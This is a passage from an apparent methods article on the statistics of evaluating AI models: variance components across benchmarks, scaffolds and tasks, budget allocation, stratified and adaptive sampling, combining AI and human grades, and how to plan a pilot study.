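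The priors therefore have a large effect on the estimates. Hardy and colleagues used their software's default priors, which allow large variances. With these priors, models account for 14% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and the model × scaffold interaction accounts for 13%. Without priors, the shares are 27% and 4%. With one scaffold, the two fits imply reliabilities of about 0.52 and 0.85. Hardy and colleagues compare five estimation methods but show no fits with other priors, so the benchmark's exact reliability is largely unknown.

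### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one regression to all nine benchmarks together, adding effects for benchmarks and their interactions. Pooling the benchmarks makes better use of the sparse data. They projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

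Squaring the published standard deviations shows the source of the gain and gives a variance between models of 0.61. The table gives the error for 126 tasks per scaffold.

| Source of error | Variance | 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold | 9 benchmarks, 1 scaffold | 9 benchmarks, 2 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
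| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Model × task | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Residual | 3.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Reliability | | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The task-level components are the largest for a single attempt, but averaging over 126 tasks reduces them to almost nothing. Spreading the tasks reduces the two benchmark interactions. Adding a second scaffold reduces the uncertainty further but doubles the number of runs.

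The gain applies only to claims about agentic tasks in general. Someone who wants to rank models on web browsing would count part of the model × benchmark variance as signal, and adding science benchmarks would not help them.

Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of 0.71. These figures exclude the cost of setting up each benchmark. The formula for the best cluster size gives 14 tasks per benchmark if setting up another benchmark costs as much as running about 28 tasks.

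They also drew random subsets of the tasks 500 times and compared the resulting model rankings with the ranking from all tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93, and the top model was the same 83% of the time. Agreement would be lower with new tasks and scaffolds, because the subsets are part of the full data and use the same scaffolds.

Benchmarks aren't interchangeable. CORE-Bench Hard separated the models best, so leaving it out lowered the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark. The pooled regression depends heavily on one general scaffold, the only one used on more than two benchmarks. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds were used on just one benchmark each.

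Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates of model ability with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of each model's scores. But three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and every interval for the difference between the two correlations included zero. The simple average is also a weak baseline, because many models had scores on only some of the nine benchmarks.

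Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a command-line interface, provides better evidence on scaffolds. It covers 17 models and six scaffolds, and the model × scaffold interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared on a single scaffold, this interaction alone gives their difference a standard error of 4.9 points, however many tasks they attempt. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only repeated runs, separated four of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, but none were separated by Messing's intervals, which also cover tasks and scaffolds. The exact reliabilities in Hardy and colleagues' study may be wrong, but for ranking models, a second or third scaffold is still likely to be a better use of the budget than more tasks.

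### Getting more from each item

*Stratified sampling* takes a fixed share of items from each topic or difficulty level, so differences between those groups no longer add to the error. This reduces the error more when the groups differ more. In Messing's MMLU data, differences between subject categories made up 7.7% of the error variance, so stratifying by category could reduce the standard error by at most 4%.

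Stratifying by difficulty can reduce uncertainty more. If a model passes 90% of the items in one half of a benchmark and 30% in the other, stratifying by half cuts the variance of its score from 0.24/n to 0.15/n and the standard error by 21%. Stratifying helps less when comparing two models on the same items, because pairing already removes the effect of shared difficulty.

To compare models, it is better to sample more heavily from items on which models tend to disagree. The best share for each group of items is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the score difference within it. Suppose that the difference between two models has a variance of 0.01 on the 80% of items that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail, and 0.35 on the remaining 20%. Taking 60% of the sample from the second group would give the same precision as sampling in proportion to group size, with half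 as many items. The analyst must still weight the groups 80:20 in the final average and must define them from other models' results. If the new models disagree more than expected on the first group, the estimate remains unbiased but the saving shrinks.

*Adaptive testing* chooses each item based on the model's earlier results. In the simplest item response model, an item that a model passes with probability P provides information P(1 − P) about its ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the items' total information. An item with a 50% chance of success is therefore as informative as about five items with a 95% chance. The standard error from a hundred items is 0.20 logits if each has a 50% chance of success, compared with 0.46 if each has a 95% chance.

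That saving assumes that the evaluator already knows each item's difficulty from other models and that a single scale describes ability. The model × task variance of 0.77 in Hardy and colleagues' data would add about a fifth to the error variance of a well-matched test. Comparisons between models that take different items also lose the benefit of pairing. Adaptive testing is most attractive when items are expensive to run and the models differ widely in ability, since a fixed test would be too easy for some models and too hard for others.

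A third method uses many cheap AI grades and a few human ones. AI judges grade N outputs, and people grade a random n of them. The estimate is

Human average on n + b × (AI average on N − AI average on n)

The second part adjusts for a human-graded subset that happened to be unusually good or bad. With the best b, and with r as the correlation between human and AI grades, the variance is

σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

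where σ² is the variance of the human grades. A bias that affects every AI grade equally cancels, so a poor judge makes the method less useful without making it misleading. The human-graded subset must be random, because the method fails if people grade only the outputs that look doubtful.

When N is very large, the number of human grades needed falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between judge and human grades. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, a single AI judge agreed with the individual voter 67.0% of the time. Averaging three judges and five wordings raised this to 72.5%. If each answer wins about equally often, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.34 and 0.45, which would reduce the number of human votes needed by about 12% and 20%. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by 81%.

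The best ratio of AI grades to human ones follows from the same cost rule:

N/n = √[c(human)/c(AI) × r²/(1 − r²)]

RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best AI grader matched a small pilot group of non-experts and cost several orders of magnitude less. If a human grade costs 1,000 times as much as an AI grade and r is 0.45, the best ratio is about 16 AI grades for each human one, which saves 18% in total. The price of an AI grade should include the cost of producing the output, which may be far higher than the cost of grading it when the output is an agent's work.

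Stratification, adaptive testing and mixed grading reduce the error from items and grades, but not the error from repositories or scaffolds, so they would have done little to reduce the uncertainty in the maintainer study.

### A pilot before the main evaluation

Evaluators usually know the prices in advance but not the variances, which a small pilot can estimate well enough to improve the design. Messing found that a pilot one-eighth the size of a full study led to the same qualitative advice, and that in simulations with standard assumptions the D study always identified the most useful single change.

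A pilot could use three models, six repositories with five issues each, two runs per issue and three judges who grade everything, which makes 180 outputs and 540 grades. The model × repository interaction would have (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10 degrees of freedom, so its true mean square could be anything from half to three times the estimate. The model × judge interaction would have only four, so its range is wider, from about a third to eight times the estimate. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that, in trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, nobody knows when an interim estimate of the intraclass correlation becomes stable. The design should therefore take the pilot's results into account but not rest on them alone.

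1. Record every grade in its own row, with labels for the model and its version, scaffold, repository, issue, run, judge, prompt wording and date. Record the money and hours spent on each repository, issue, run and grade as well. Two runs per issue are the minimum for separating chance from a model's real advantage on that issue, and the judges must grade each output without seeing the others' marks.

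2. Fit a crossed mixed model with the model interactions, and calculate an interval for each variance component. If a component comes out as zero, use the upper end of its interval as well as the estimate. Leave out one judge, repository or scaffold at a time to see whether a single one produces most of the variance.

3. Decide which facets the claim treats as random and what size of difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the standard error should be at most the difference divided by 2.8, or less when there are few clusters. List the designs that the budget allows and compare them under both the estimated and the largest plausible variances. If none is precise enough, narrow the claim, for example to the repositories or scaffolds used. Make this choice from the variances and prices, before looking at which model is ahead.

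4. Report the number of levels of every facet, which of them the error bar treats as random, and the variance components with their intervals. Publish the individual grades if the tasks can be made public, so that others can calculate the error for a different claim. If the main study's variances turn out to be larger than the pilot's, use the new ones for the final interval, even if it is then too wide to decide the comparison.
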